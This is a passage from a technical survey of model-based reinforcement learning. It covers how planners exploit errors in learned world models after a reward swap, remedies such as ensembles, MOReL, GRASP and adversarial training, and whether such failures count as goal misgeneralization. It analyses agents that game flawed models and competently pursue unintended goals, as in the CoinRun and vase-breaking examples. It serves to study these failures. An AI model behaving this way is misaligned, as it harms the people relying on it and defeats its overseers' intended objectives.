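A simulator allows a more direct check of a single failed plan. *PhyLatent* (2026) resets the simulator to the moment of the decision, executes a candidate plan and compares its predicted and true costs. A large gap suggests that the prediction is wrong. If the costs agree but the plan still failed, the distance to the goal image is a poor measure of success. Min and colleagues check the reward in a similar way. They run several plans from the same state and compare the plan with the lowest latent cost to the one that physically ends closest to the goal.

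Without a simulator, the easiest test is to score a known solution, since it needs only a recorded demonstration that reached the goal. After a swap to an unfamiliar reward, there may be no such demonstration, which makes the test harder.

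## Can exploitation be prevented without giving up unfamiliar goals?

Exploitation can be prevented only in part without giving up unfamiliar goals. A planner that stays close to its training data exploits its model less, but it also gives up goals that lie beyond that data. Restricting the search blocks some exploits but also some good plans. Correcting the model helps mostly where someone has looked for errors. Of these remedies, only new information about the environment brings more goals within reach, and the agent has to collect most of it before anyone knows the goal.

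### Averaging over several models

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built the planner PETS on this idea. Each of its networks predicts a probability distribution over next states. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes how PETS scores a sequence of actions:

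1. **Copy the state.** The planner places many copies of the current state, called particles, at the start.
2. **Move the particles.** The networks predict a distribution for each particle's next state, and the planner samples from it. It repeats this for every action in the sequence.
3. **Score each path.** The reward function rates the whole path of each particle.
4. **Average.** The mean over all particles is the score of the sequence.

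On the simulated cheetah, PETS matched one standard model-free method with 8 times less experience and another with 125 times less. Its reward is also easy to change, because only the third step uses it.

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between networks. Suppose that each network's error in a plan's value has a part that all the networks share, with variance σ_c², and a part of its own, with variance σ_e². The average over M networks then has an error variance of

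σ_c² + σ_e²/M.

With five networks, a total variance of 1 and 1,000 plans that are all worth 0, the best-looking plan comes out as follows:

| Shared part of the variance | Variance between networks | Predicted value of the best-looking plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.4 |
| Half | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| All | 0 | 3.2 |

In the last row, the networks agree perfectly, so averaging them doesn't help. Such agreement is plausible when the training data is misleading. Networks trained on the Wall recordings with the wrong positions could all learn the same wrong rate of movement, and networks trained only on successful demonstrations could all learn to ignore the actions.

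Ensembles did not prevent exploitation in the simulations that Lutter and colleagues ran. Planning with ensembles of five networks still produced the humanoid that floated in mid-air and the ball that passed through the cup. Ensembles did double the reward on ball in cup for deterministic models, although adding networks beyond about the fifth made no noticeable difference. The networks also disagreed more where errors are likely, such as when the walker touched the floor. But the planner averaged their rewards without penalising disagreement, so a penalty might have ruled out some of the plans that exploited model errors.

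Computing time and memory are another obstacle, since both grow in proportion to the number of networks. Five copies of a video model with billions of parameters would need a lot of both. RAW-Dream's noise filter needs less, but a single model's predictions can be consistent even where it has no relevant training data.

### Ending every rollout at the edge of the data

A large enough reward can outweigh MOPO's penalty for uncertainty. *MOReL* (2020) draws a hard boundary instead. It divides all pairs of state and action into known and unknown ones, and changes the model so that every unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT:

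- if (s, a) is known, the next state comes from T̂(s′ | s, a);
- if (s, a) is unknown, the next state is HALT, where the rollout stays for good and receives the penalty −κ.

As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, MOReL classifies a state-action pair as unknown if the predictions of the networks in its ensemble differ by more than a set threshold. It therefore misses any error on which the networks agree.

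The guarantee for this method depends on how long the best policy can stay in the known region. *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020) identifies the key term as the expected value of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps before that policy first reaches an unknown pair. At γ = 0.99, this term is 0.90 if the policy leaves the known region after 10 steps, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.01 after 500. T is usually large for the goal pursued in the recordings, but it may be very small for a distant new goal, in which case the guarantee allows a large loss. The planner will look for another route, or give up the goal if there is none.

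The boundary can also attract the planner after a reward swap. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in a similar way but gives the final state a reward of 0 instead of a penalty. This works if all other rewards are positive. Suppose the new reward is −1 for every step until the robot reaches a goal 20 steps away. With γ = 0.9, the route to the goal is worth about −8.8, but a first move into unknown territory is worth −1 because the rollout ends there. The planner would then choose to enter the region it was supposed to avoid. Anyone who swaps the reward has to check that ending a rollout at the boundary is worse than any return the new reward can produce.

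### Preferring plans that resemble the recordings

Another way to stay near the data is to compare whole stretches of a plan with recorded behaviour. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, use a network that learns to remove noise. During training, it receives recorded trajectories with random noise added and has to restore the originals. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², the best possible network g satisfies

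g(x) − x = σ² ∇ log p(x),

where p is the density of the noisy data. The correction therefore points towards more common trajectories and tends to be larger for unusual ones. If the clean data follows a standard normal distribution and σ² = 0.25, for example, the network moves a value of 0.5 by 0.1 and a value of 4 by 0.8. A planner can penalise plans that the network would change a lot.

Boney and colleagues found that their method improved planning with both gradient-based and sampling planners. The method also takes the actions into account, which a novelty score for the predicted end state does not, so the network can react to a rare pairing of an ordinary action and an ordinary state.

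The density p describes what the behaviour policy did, so a plan can be rare under p and still be sound. If the recorded ant always ran forward, a plan to run sideways has low density whether or not the model predicts it correctly. The round-trip check restricts unfamiliar plans less, because it compares a plan with the model's own predictions rather than with how often similar behaviour appears in the data.

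### Searching fewer policies

A planner that considers fewer policies has fewer chances to exploit an error. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the earlier result on short horizons to any restricted set of policies Π. Let π* be the best policy of all, ρ the best one in Π, and ρ̂ the policy in Π that looks best in the model. Then

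J(π*, T, R) − J(ρ̂, T, R) ≤ [J(π*, T, R) − J(ρ, T, R)] + 2 max |J(p, T, R) − J(p, T̂, R)|,

where the maximum is over all policies p in Π. The bracket is the loss from excluding better policies. It can only shrink as Π grows. The last term is twice the model's worst error on the policies that remain, and it can only grow.

One way to restrict Π is to make the policy act at random with probability ε, so that it can't rely on an exact sequence of actions. In random environments with ten states, a moderate ε worked best, and the best ε fell as the model learned from more data. Another way is to use a small policy network. Arumugam and colleagues trained a model of Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land gently, and then trained policies with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units inside that model. Larger policies kept scoring higher in the model, but their scores in the actual task fell beyond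 about 250 units.

These settings depend on the reward. A network just large enough to land a spacecraft may be too small for a more complicated manoeuvre, and the bracket in the bound would then grow. Noise doesn't stop the planner from exploiting large, simple errors. In the corridor with the false door to room B, the model assigns a value of 9 − 4.05ε to a robot that usually goes right and 0.9 + 4.05ε to one that usually goes left, so the planner chooses right for every ε below 1. Noise only stops exploits that need precise timing, like the movements that made fireballs disappear.

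### Blocking gradients through predicted states

Gradient-based planners can also exploit the model by adjusting its inputs. Psenka and colleagues' planner, GRASP, treats intermediate states as variables. They found that a tiny change to a state could make the model predict an immediate jump to the goal without any action, even though the changed state looked almost the same as a real one.

GRASP therefore ignores part of the gradient. If F is the world model and g the goal state, it minimises

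Σ ‖F(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖² + λ Σ ‖F(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − g‖².

The bar over sₜ means that the planner treats this state as a constant when it computes the gradient. The planner can still change an action to improve a prediction, but it can't alter the state to exploit the model's errors. The second sum pulls every predicted state towards the goal, because otherwise nothing would move the plan in that direction.

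On Push-T with a horizon of 40, success was 59.0 per cent with gradients blocked and 46.6 per cent without blocking. But Psenka and colleagues measured success in the learned model, so an adversarial plan would count as a success. The result shows that blocking gradients makes the search more effective, but not that it produces fewer false plans.

They also proved that some such compromise is unavoidable, because no differentiable loss can ignore the model's gradients with respect to states and still have only dynamically consistent plans as its minima. GRASP compensates by periodically taking gradient steps through an ordinary rollout. Success fell to 1.6 per cent without these steps, but including them restores part of the route that the method was designed to block.

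For a new goal, GRASP has the advantage of not comparing plans with old behaviour, and it needs no retraining. But it can't correct a false door, because the planner can exploit the door with actions alone.

### Training on the planner's mistakes

Instead of restricting the planner, one can correct the model where the planner uses it. Agrawal and colleagues tested two versions of this for gradient-based planning. The first, *online world modeling*, works like this:

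1. **Plan.** The planner searches for actions that lead from the start of a recorded trajectory to its end.
2. **Execute.** A simulator runs those actions and returns the states that really follow.
3. **Retrain.** The model learns from the corrected trajectory, and the cycle repeats.

The second, *adversarial world modeling*, needs no simulator. For each recorded step, a computer finds small changes δ to the latent state and the action that make the model's prediction worse. The model then trains on the changed inputs:

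minimise over the weights of f: max over small δ of ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖².

The target z′ stays the recorded next state, so the model learns to give similar predictions for similar inputs. This removes many of the local minima in which gradient planners get stuck. But the changes to the inputs have to be small, because a different action can have a different result. Large changes to the latent state made planning worse.

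The table compares success rates over 50 trials, with replanning. All columns use gradient-based planning except the last, which uses CEM with the original model.

| Task | Original model | Online | Adversarial | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reaching arm | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

Online training didn't help on two of the three tasks, and it didn't reduce the gap between predicted and real distances to the goal, though adversarial training did. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that poor coverage is not necessarily the cause of the gap, and that more data alone won't make gradient-based planning work. The result is surprising, but the test was small. The model made only one pass through the new trajectories, and PointMaze had just 500.

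### Asking people which transitions look real

Collecting corrections is hard without a simulator. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes getting them from people, who see two short predictions of movement and pick the one that looks more physically realistic. They must not be asked which one does the task better, because they might prefer a prediction in which the robot passes through a wall and reaches its goal in three steps instead of seven.

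The model assigns each segment σ a log-likelihood,

ℓ(σ) = Σ log T̂(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

and the probability that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ is taken as 1/(1 + exp(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀))). Training makes the preferred segment more likely under the model. People commonly train reward models with the same formula, but here it changes the dynamics.

Preferences carry little information, so with randomly chosen questions it took about a million labels to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore draws most of its questions from states where an ensemble's predictions differ, retrains, and measures the differences again. The next table shows the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly in small mazes after 1,600 labels.

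| Maze | Before | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On Sokoban, random questions made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. All the labels came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so the results don't show how well human judgments would work. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors, not whether plans succeeded. In a 10-by-10 maze with four moves per square, 97.2 per cent accuracy could leave about 11 wrong transitions, and one was enough to trap the robot in the corridor.

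### Does a new reward need a new repair?

The answer depends on how the method chooses what to correct. Online world modeling corrects errors that affect the planner's chosen plans, and those plans depend on the reward. While the corridor robot earns its reward in room A, no number of repair rounds would remove the false door from the model. After the reward moves to room B, the first failed attempt exposes the error. Repair therefore has to continue under the new reward, and the robot will try at least one bad plan before the model is corrected.

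This method also cannot correct the opposite error, where the model predicts a wall in place of a real door, because the planner never tries the door. Planning and retraining therefore mainly remove errors that make plans look too good.

Adversarial world modeling and RENEW don't use a reward to choose their training examples, so in principle one repair works for every goal. However, adversarial training only covers steps near the recorded ones. RENEW can query unfamiliar steps, but it relies on disagreement to find them. CureWM's repair carried over to only some new tasks.

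### Exploring for the worst case

If the future reward is unknown, an agent can explore in a way that minimises the harm from the worst possible reward. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) extends this approach to a robot that may also face different surroundings, such as steeper ground or more objects. The aim is to find the world model that minimises the largest loss across all rewards and surroundings.

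For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss from planning with the model is at most

(4γ/(1−γ)²) · E,

where E is the average share of probability that the model misplaces along the rollouts of an exploration policy. That policy seeks out the largest errors, so E is at least as large for it as for any policy that a future reward could favour. The bound therefore holds for every reward at once. It is demanding, however. At γ = 0.9, the factor is 360, so E must be below about 0.028 before the bound says anything at all, since no policy can lose more than 10.

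The bound also assumes that the latent state keeps all the information that any reward could depend on. The algorithm, WAKER, estimates E from the disagreement of an ensemble:

1. **Choose the surroundings.** In 20 per cent of episodes, WAKER picks them at random. Otherwise it favours those with the largest estimated error.
2. **Explore.** Plan2Explore's exploration policy collects an episode there.
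3. **Update.** The world model trains on the new data, and imagined rollouts update the error estimates.

Rigter and colleagues then gave the agents rewards for several tasks but no further experience. In Clean Up, a robot pushes coloured blocks to places that depend on the task. In the other tasks, simulated bodies move over uneven ground. The table shows average scores in the worst 10 of 100 random environments.

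| Task | Random choice of surroundings | WAKER |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, sort | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Clean Up, sort in reverse | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Clean Up, push | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Walker, walk | 749 | 818 |
| Walker, run | 280 | 313 |
| Hopper, stand | 662 | 640 |

In Clean Up with one more block than in training, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.53. The model's worst prediction errors also fell, which suggests that better predictions caused the gains. How the robot explored within each environment mattered even more. WAKER scored 0.01 on the first task when random actions replaced Plan2Explore. Training only in the most complex environments didn't help either, with a score of 0.24.

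The theory covers all rewards, but the experiments tested each type of robot on only three to five. They are therefore better evidence of robustness to new surroundings than to new goals.

### Deciding what to leave unexplored

Exploring everything is slow, and most of what an agent learns may never matter. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, argue for exploring only where the current reward looks promising. Their agent scores possible actions by

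Σ r + α Σ u,

with both sums over a short predicted path. The uncertainty u is again the disagreement of an ensemble. In the real environment α is positive, so the agent tries uncertain actions that may pay well. When it generates rollouts for training its policy, α is negative, and it avoids them. Adding this to existing methods nearly doubled how efficiently they used experience, and raised final performance by 9.6 to 32.8 per cent on three groups of tasks.

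This is an efficient way to learn one task, but it ties the data to that task's reward. Wang and colleagues give the many ways a simulated body can fall as an example of experience that isn't worth collecting, but that experience would be the most useful data for a robot that later has to fall without breaking anything.

The same conflict remains after training. Suppose the corridor does have a door to room B, but no recording shows anyone trying it, and B gives a reward of 1 per step while A gives 0.1. MOReL treats the move as unknown and sends the robot to A. Its prediction is reliable, but the robot gets a return of 0.9 instead of 9. A lower threshold for caution would make the planner reject more moves, while a higher one would also make it accept doors elsewhere that don't exist. A single attempt to go right would show whether this door exists, and the answer would hold for every future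 reward. If the attempt is too dangerous, someone who knows the building could supply the answer, but the planner can't find it by searching its model more carefully.

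## Is exploitation under a swapped reward a failure of goal or of capability?

Exploitation under a swapped reward is usually a failure of capability. The planner optimises the reward it received, but its world model wrongly predicts the results of its actions. However, a world model trained on an old reward can make a planner behave exactly as if it were still optimising that reward. The cause is still a wrong prediction, but the behaviour fits common definitions of a goal failure. The distinction matters because the two failures need different repairs.

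### What counts as goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, mostly ignoring the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. If the agent dies or gets stuck instead, its capabilities have failed.

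An earlier version of their paper used the term "objective robustness failure", so older texts contrast objective robustness with capability robustness. The researchers say that goals roughly correspond to understanding the reward, and capabilities to understanding the dynamics. On that view, an error in a world model is a capability failure.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, one in which it comes from an agent pursuing some reward and one in which it comes from a "device" following a fixed policy d:

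p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d),

where η gives the prior probability of each reward or device. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the agent explanation is, on average, the more probable one. In a small grid, this gave a 99.99 per cent probability of an agent for a policy that always went to the goal's old position. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was 7 per cent.

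Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They count it as capable if a little tuning, such as brief further training, would make it do the task well. Without that tuning, its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the partner it was following took a wrong order, the agent kept following and losing points, which is goal misgeneralization. The agent also got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down, but that failure does not meet the definition.

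Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe when training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the same corner, so going to the corner works almost as well as going to the cheese. Call a maze *distinguishing* if a mouse that pursues the corner perfectly can lose more than C of the return there. Such mazes make up a share α of training and β of later use. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and a mouse that always heads for the corner loses nothing in the other mazes, it loses at most α in training. A training method that accepts any policy within ε of the best can therefore produce this mouse whenever α ≤ ε. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, C = 0.5 and β = 1, the mouse would lose at most 1 per cent of the possible return in training but could lose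 more than half of it afterwards.

Other definitions are stricter or looser. *CoinRun* (2023) requires a single other reward that the agent maximises both in training and in the new environment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to be optimal for the training objective in every training environment. In the new environments, the agent must be optimal for some other objective and do very badly on the original one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes goal misgeneralization more loosely, as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data. Taken literally, that would include a video model that has wrongly learned that cups never fall.

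None of these definitions quite fits reward swapping, because they keep the intended reward the same and change the environment, whereas a swap changes the reward and can leave the environment alone. The obvious way to adapt them is to treat the new reward as the intended goal. But the planner never trained with that reward, so nothing in its training could have discouraged it from pursuing the old one (α is zero, in the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues).

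### A correct reward and a false belief

The best argument for calling exploitation a capability failure is that correcting the model corrects the behaviour. The corridor robot goes right only because its model predicts a door where there is a wall. Once the model predicts the wall, the robot goes left under the same reward.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a model-based planner to explain why the distinction matters. A better dynamics model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the planner's learned reward is biased, it can make things worse, because the planner then pursues the wrong goal more competently. Suppose a user wants the robot in room A, the learned reward wrongly favours room B, and the dynamics model omits a door to B. The robot goes to A only because of that error, and correcting the model would send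 it to B.

The definition by Friedl and colleagues also suggests a failure of capability. They cite a proof that an agent whose behaviour stays optimal however the environment changes must have learned the environment's true causal structure. A planner that has learned the wrong dynamics could therefore hardly meet their standard for competently pursuing another goal, unless that goal doesn't depend on the dynamics, as with "always push right".

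The definition by Shah and colleagues is a problem for this answer, though. The corridor robot would need to retrain on only one failed move to find the best real policy, so by their test it was already capable of the task. Under this test, a failure counts less as one of capability the easier the model is to repair. Calling the failure goal misgeneralization would still require another goal that fits the behaviour. Shah and colleagues chose examples in which the system did nearly as well as possible at some "non-trivial task", and pushing against a wall hardly qualifies. They also call their definition of capability provisional. For planners, it seems better to ask what the system can do with its present model.

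Another weakness of the argument is that it treats the reward function as the only part of the agent that encodes its goal. After a swap, an agent like TD-MPC2 still has a value function that predicts returns under the old reward. If that function dominates its decisions, the agent keeps pursuing the old reward however accurate its dynamics model is, which is a goal failure by almost any definition.

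### Errors that lean towards the old task

The argument that exploitation is a goal failure is based on the behaviour of the whole system. If the world model's errors consistently favour the old task, the planner may competently produce an outcome that the new reward doesn't call for. A user who saw only the behaviour would say the robot had ignored its instructions.

Different parts of one agent can also favour different goals, as Langosco and colleagues found in CoinRun. The critic, which estimates how good a state is, gave its highest values to states next to the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. The actor, which chooses the moves, had simply learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave higher values to the near side. Predicting the agent's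 behaviour from the critic alone would therefore have given the wrong answer.

Planning at two levels further blurs the line between goal and capability failures, because the upper planner's prediction becomes the lower planner's goal. If the upper model wrongly predicts that the arm can pass through a shelf, the lower planner receives an impossible goal. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a related point about agents that propose their own targets. Judging whether a target is reachable is a capability, but an agent with fewer false beliefs about reachability also chooses fewer bad targets, so correcting those beliefs reduces both kinds of failure.

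However, errors can contain an old goal without making the system pursue it. In the ball example, the controller that produced the recordings tried to keep the ball at a height of 62.5. A planner using the model trained on those recordings repeats the same action at every step, whatever the ball's height. With a new target of 30, the ball rises from 47.5, passes 62.5 on the seventh step and keeps rising. With a target of 80, it falls by 1.25 per step. The planner doesn't steer towards 62.5 in either case. The errors count as a goal failure only if they bring about a consistent outcome, which a bias in the predictions doesn't guarantee.

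### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Some would say there is no fact of the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. They treat a policy as the output of a planner p applied to a reward R, so that π = p(R), where p covers everything that turns a reward into behaviour, including biases and false beliefs. They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. A planner that returns π whatever reward it receives is enough to prove this.

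These four combinations all produce a robot that always goes right in the corridor:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Goes right whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving right, 0 for moving left |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for moving right, 0 for moving left |
| Maximises the return in a model with a false door | 1 per step in B, 0.1 per step in A |

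The last row describes the actual robot, and the other three follow Armstrong and Mindermann's general construction. Watching the robot for longer wouldn't help, because their proof already assumes that the observer knows the complete policy and the environment.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. A short program can build each of the first three combinations from the policy itself, so they are close to the simplest explanations possible. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that a realistic account of a person's biases and wishes is more complex than these artificial ones. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake,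 and that observation can't supply them.

Engineers have an advantage over someone who watches people, because they can open the planner and change its parts. If they move the whole reward to room A, the actual robot goes left. That rules out the planner that always goes right and any explanation with a fixed hidden reward for moving right.

No such swap can distinguish the real planner from one that minimises the negative of whatever reward the engineers supply, because the two behave identically. To reject the second, the engineers have to assume that the planner is meant to maximise the numbers in the reward function. This assumption is normative, but few people would dispute it. The objection is more serious if the world model learned from the old reward, since part of the old goal may then be inside the component that engineers call the model.

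### Turning a false belief into a goal

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a formal version of this ambiguity. Whenever a model ranks two policies the wrong way round, there is another reward under which the wrong choice is correct in the real environment. The proof constructs it:

1. **Take an exploited pair.** Let π be the policy that the model prefers and π′ the one that is really better under the reward R.
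2. **Count the real visits.** Let F and F′ be the discounted visit counts of π and π′ under the real dynamics. The two policies have different real returns, so F and F′ must differ somewhere.
3. **Define a reward from the difference.** For every state and action, set Rₓ(s, a) = F(s, a) − F′(s, a). This pays for whatever π does more often than π′ and charges for whatever it does less often.
4. **Compare the returns.** A return is the sum of rewards times visit counts, so

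   J(π, T, Rₓ) − J(π′, T, Rₓ) = Σ Rₓ(s, a) · [F(s, a) − F′(s, a)] = Σ [F(s, a) − F′(s, a)]².

   A sum of squares that are not all zero is positive, so π is better than π′ under Rₓ.

In the corridor, π always goes right and π′ always goes left. With γ = 0.9, the construction gives:

| State and action | Visits, always right | Visits, always left | Rₓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, right | 10 | 0 | 10 |
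| Corridor, left | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Room A, left | 0 | 9 | −9 |

Under Rₓ, always going right earns 10 × 10 = 100, and always going left earns −1 − 81 = −82. An agent with this reward and a perfect model would push against the wall forever. It would value the pushing itself and dislike being in room A.

The result ranks only the two policies in the pair. A third may do better still, so the higher-ranked policy is not necessarily a sensible choice. Suppose π goes left with a probability of 0.2 at each step in the corridor, and π′ always goes left. Under the new reward, π then has a return of −8.6 and π′ a return of −23.4, but always going right would earn 28.6.

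The proof also doesn't use the false model once the two policies have been chosen. It works for any two policies with different visit counts, even if the planner made no mistake. One can therefore always find a goal that fits a choice, so finding one isn't evidence that the system has that goal. But the two explanations predict different behaviour after another swap. If the reward moves entirely to room A, a planner whose model contains the false door goes left, while an agent that values pushing stays at the wall.

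### Why the reverse does not always work

A wrong goal can't always be rewritten as a false belief about the dynamics. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a simple counterexample. Suppose the intended reward is 1 for every move to the left, wherever the agent is, but the agent has learned a reward that is 1 for every move to the right. With γ = 0.9, always going left has a return of 10 under the intended reward, and always going right has a return of 0.

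These returns are the same in every environment, because neither the reward nor either policy depends on the state. No false belief about doors or walls could make "always right" look better than "always left" under the intended reward. An agent that prefers "always right" must be using a different reward or choosing badly. So a single wrong choice is sometimes enough to rule out a false belief about the dynamics, though never a different goal.

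The paper also suggests viewing goal misgeneralization as exploitation of a training-time model. On this view, CoinRun's training levels are an imperfect model of the later levels, where moving right no longer works. The comparison is useful, but here the training process exploits the model by selecting a policy that scores well on the training levels. The finished agent need not have a false belief about where the coin is.

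### Four tests

Since one failure can fit both explanations, the tests have to change something and see how the system responds.

| Test | Suggests a false belief | Suggests a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the model and keep the reward | The intended result improves | The result stays bad or gets worse |
| Try several rewards | The failures change with the reward | The same unwanted outcome keeps returning |
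| Compare predicted and achieved return | The achieved return is much lower | The two agree, but the user wanted something else |
| Start from many states | The system fails in different ways | It reaches the same wrong outcome from everywhere |

Correcting the model is the most informative test because it changes the suspected cause. It is also the hardest, since nobody has the true dynamics outside a simulator. If the planner measures distances in a latent space, the encoder should stay fixed, because retraining it would also change the reward.

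The other tests can mislead when used alone. If the model predicts a wall in place of a real door to B, the robot goes to A, where the predicted and achieved returns are both 0.9. The robot seems to prefer A, but only because its model omits the door. Starting the robot from many states can also mislead. If the model predicts a door where there is only a wall at the end of a long corridor, the robot would walk to that wall from every starting point. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, it could well count as having the goal of reaching the wall, although its reward is in B.

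If changing the reward fixes the behaviour, that alone doesn't show that the original reward was wrong, because a change to the planner's objective can also compensate for errors in the world model. MOPO's penalty does this for regions where the model is unreliable.

### An adversarial plan on the Wall task

The clearest case is the Wall task from *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. In one example, the plan reached the goal after ten iterations of CEM. After 30 iterations, the model still predicted success, but the dot ended on the wrong side of the wall. On this task and two others, the full search lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200. The planner was successfully optimizing its objective, but in a model that didn't match the actual environment.

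The correction test has also been done here. With the same kind of goal and the same planner, further training on correct position labels removed most of the failures. The failures it removed were therefore failures of capability. The experiment doesn't establish what caused the rest.

The round-trip check shows the problem with judging the failure by its repair. It changed only the cost and left the false dynamics in place, yet it nearly matched that improvement. Someone who knew only about this repair might conclude that the planner had the wrong objective.

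The published results don't include the other two tests in a useful form. Every problem had its own start and goal, but the paper doesn't report whether the failed plans tended to end in the same places. If they did, incorrect labels would still be a more likely explanation than a hidden goal of reaching those places, because correcting the labels helped so much.

### A success-biased video model with an avoidance goal

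A video model trained only on safe deliveries could lead a planner to move too fast and drop a cup, even if the planner's reward penalises drops. Nobody has tested this. Such a drop would be a capability failure, because neither the demonstrators nor the user wanted the cup to fall, and the planner would have chosen a slower plan if the model had predicted the fall.

Now suppose the new goal is to leave the cup on the table, and the planner starts its search from a policy trained on the demonstrations. If the model predicts the same outcome for the different grips, the search finds no improvement on the policy's suggestions, and the robot lifts the cup. This time the robot skilfully achieves the demonstrators' goal from many starting positions. The whole system has misgeneralized its goal, even though its reward function is correct.

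Replacing the policy's suggested actions with random ones would help to locate the cause. If the robot then lifted the cup only occasionally, the old goal would have come mainly from the policy. The model's inability to tell the grips apart would still be part of the cause, because a planner with a better model would have rejected the policy's suggestions.

Xu and colleagues corrected such a model and reduced two faults on some tasks: predicting success too often, which looks like a preference for the old task, and failing to tell good actions from bad ones, which is ignorance of what the actions do. They also compared successes and failures within 21 groups, each with one kind and strength of disturbance. The average AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.71, so the corrected model had learned more than which disturbances are usually harmful. It is unknown whether this would be enough for a planner with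 an avoidance goal.

### A value-equivalent model with a new reward

The hardest case to classify is a model that is exactly right about the old reward. Suppose that the new reward adds a term X to the old one:

R_new = R_old + X.

A value-equivalent model predicts the correct return for every policy under R_old. If the old reward never depended on X, the model may have learned nothing about it and predict the same total x for every policy. Then

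J(π, T̂, R_new) = J(π, T̂, R_old) + x = J(π, T, R_old) + x.

Adding the same number to every policy's return doesn't change how the policies rank, so the planner chooses the policy that is best in the real world under the *old* reward.

This happens to the robot that has to move a cup past a vase. Its model leaves out the breakage, so the planner moves the cup straight across, as it did before the swap, instead of taking the long way round. The robot ends with a return of −9, whereas doing nothing would have earned 0.

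The four tests give conflicting results for this robot. If the engineers add a penalty for scratching the table or spilling a drink, and the model omits those things too, the robot still takes the route that was best under the old reward. It would do the same from other starting points. Both results suggest that it is pursuing the old goal. The other two tests point to a false belief, because the achieved return is far lower than the predicted one, and the robot would take the long way if its model included the vase.

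The behaviour also fits the definition in *CoinRun* (2023), because the old reward explains what the robot does both before and after the swap. It is reasonable to call the behaviour goal misgeneralization and its cause a capability failure. The repair has to address that cause, since a larger penalty for breaking the vase would change nothing while the model predicts that the penalty will never apply.

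Langosco and colleagues argue that pursuing a wrong goal can be more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent uses its skills to reach states that may be arbitrarily bad. The cup robot fits this concern because its skill at the old task leads it to break the vase, so it does worse than a robot that never moves.

This case is still hypothetical. MuZero's models are only approximately value equivalent, even for the agent's own behaviour, so a real planner would probably mix old habits with less predictable mistakes. The result also depends on the old reward remaining part of the new one. If the new reward consisted only of X, the planner would rate every plan equally and show no consistent goal.
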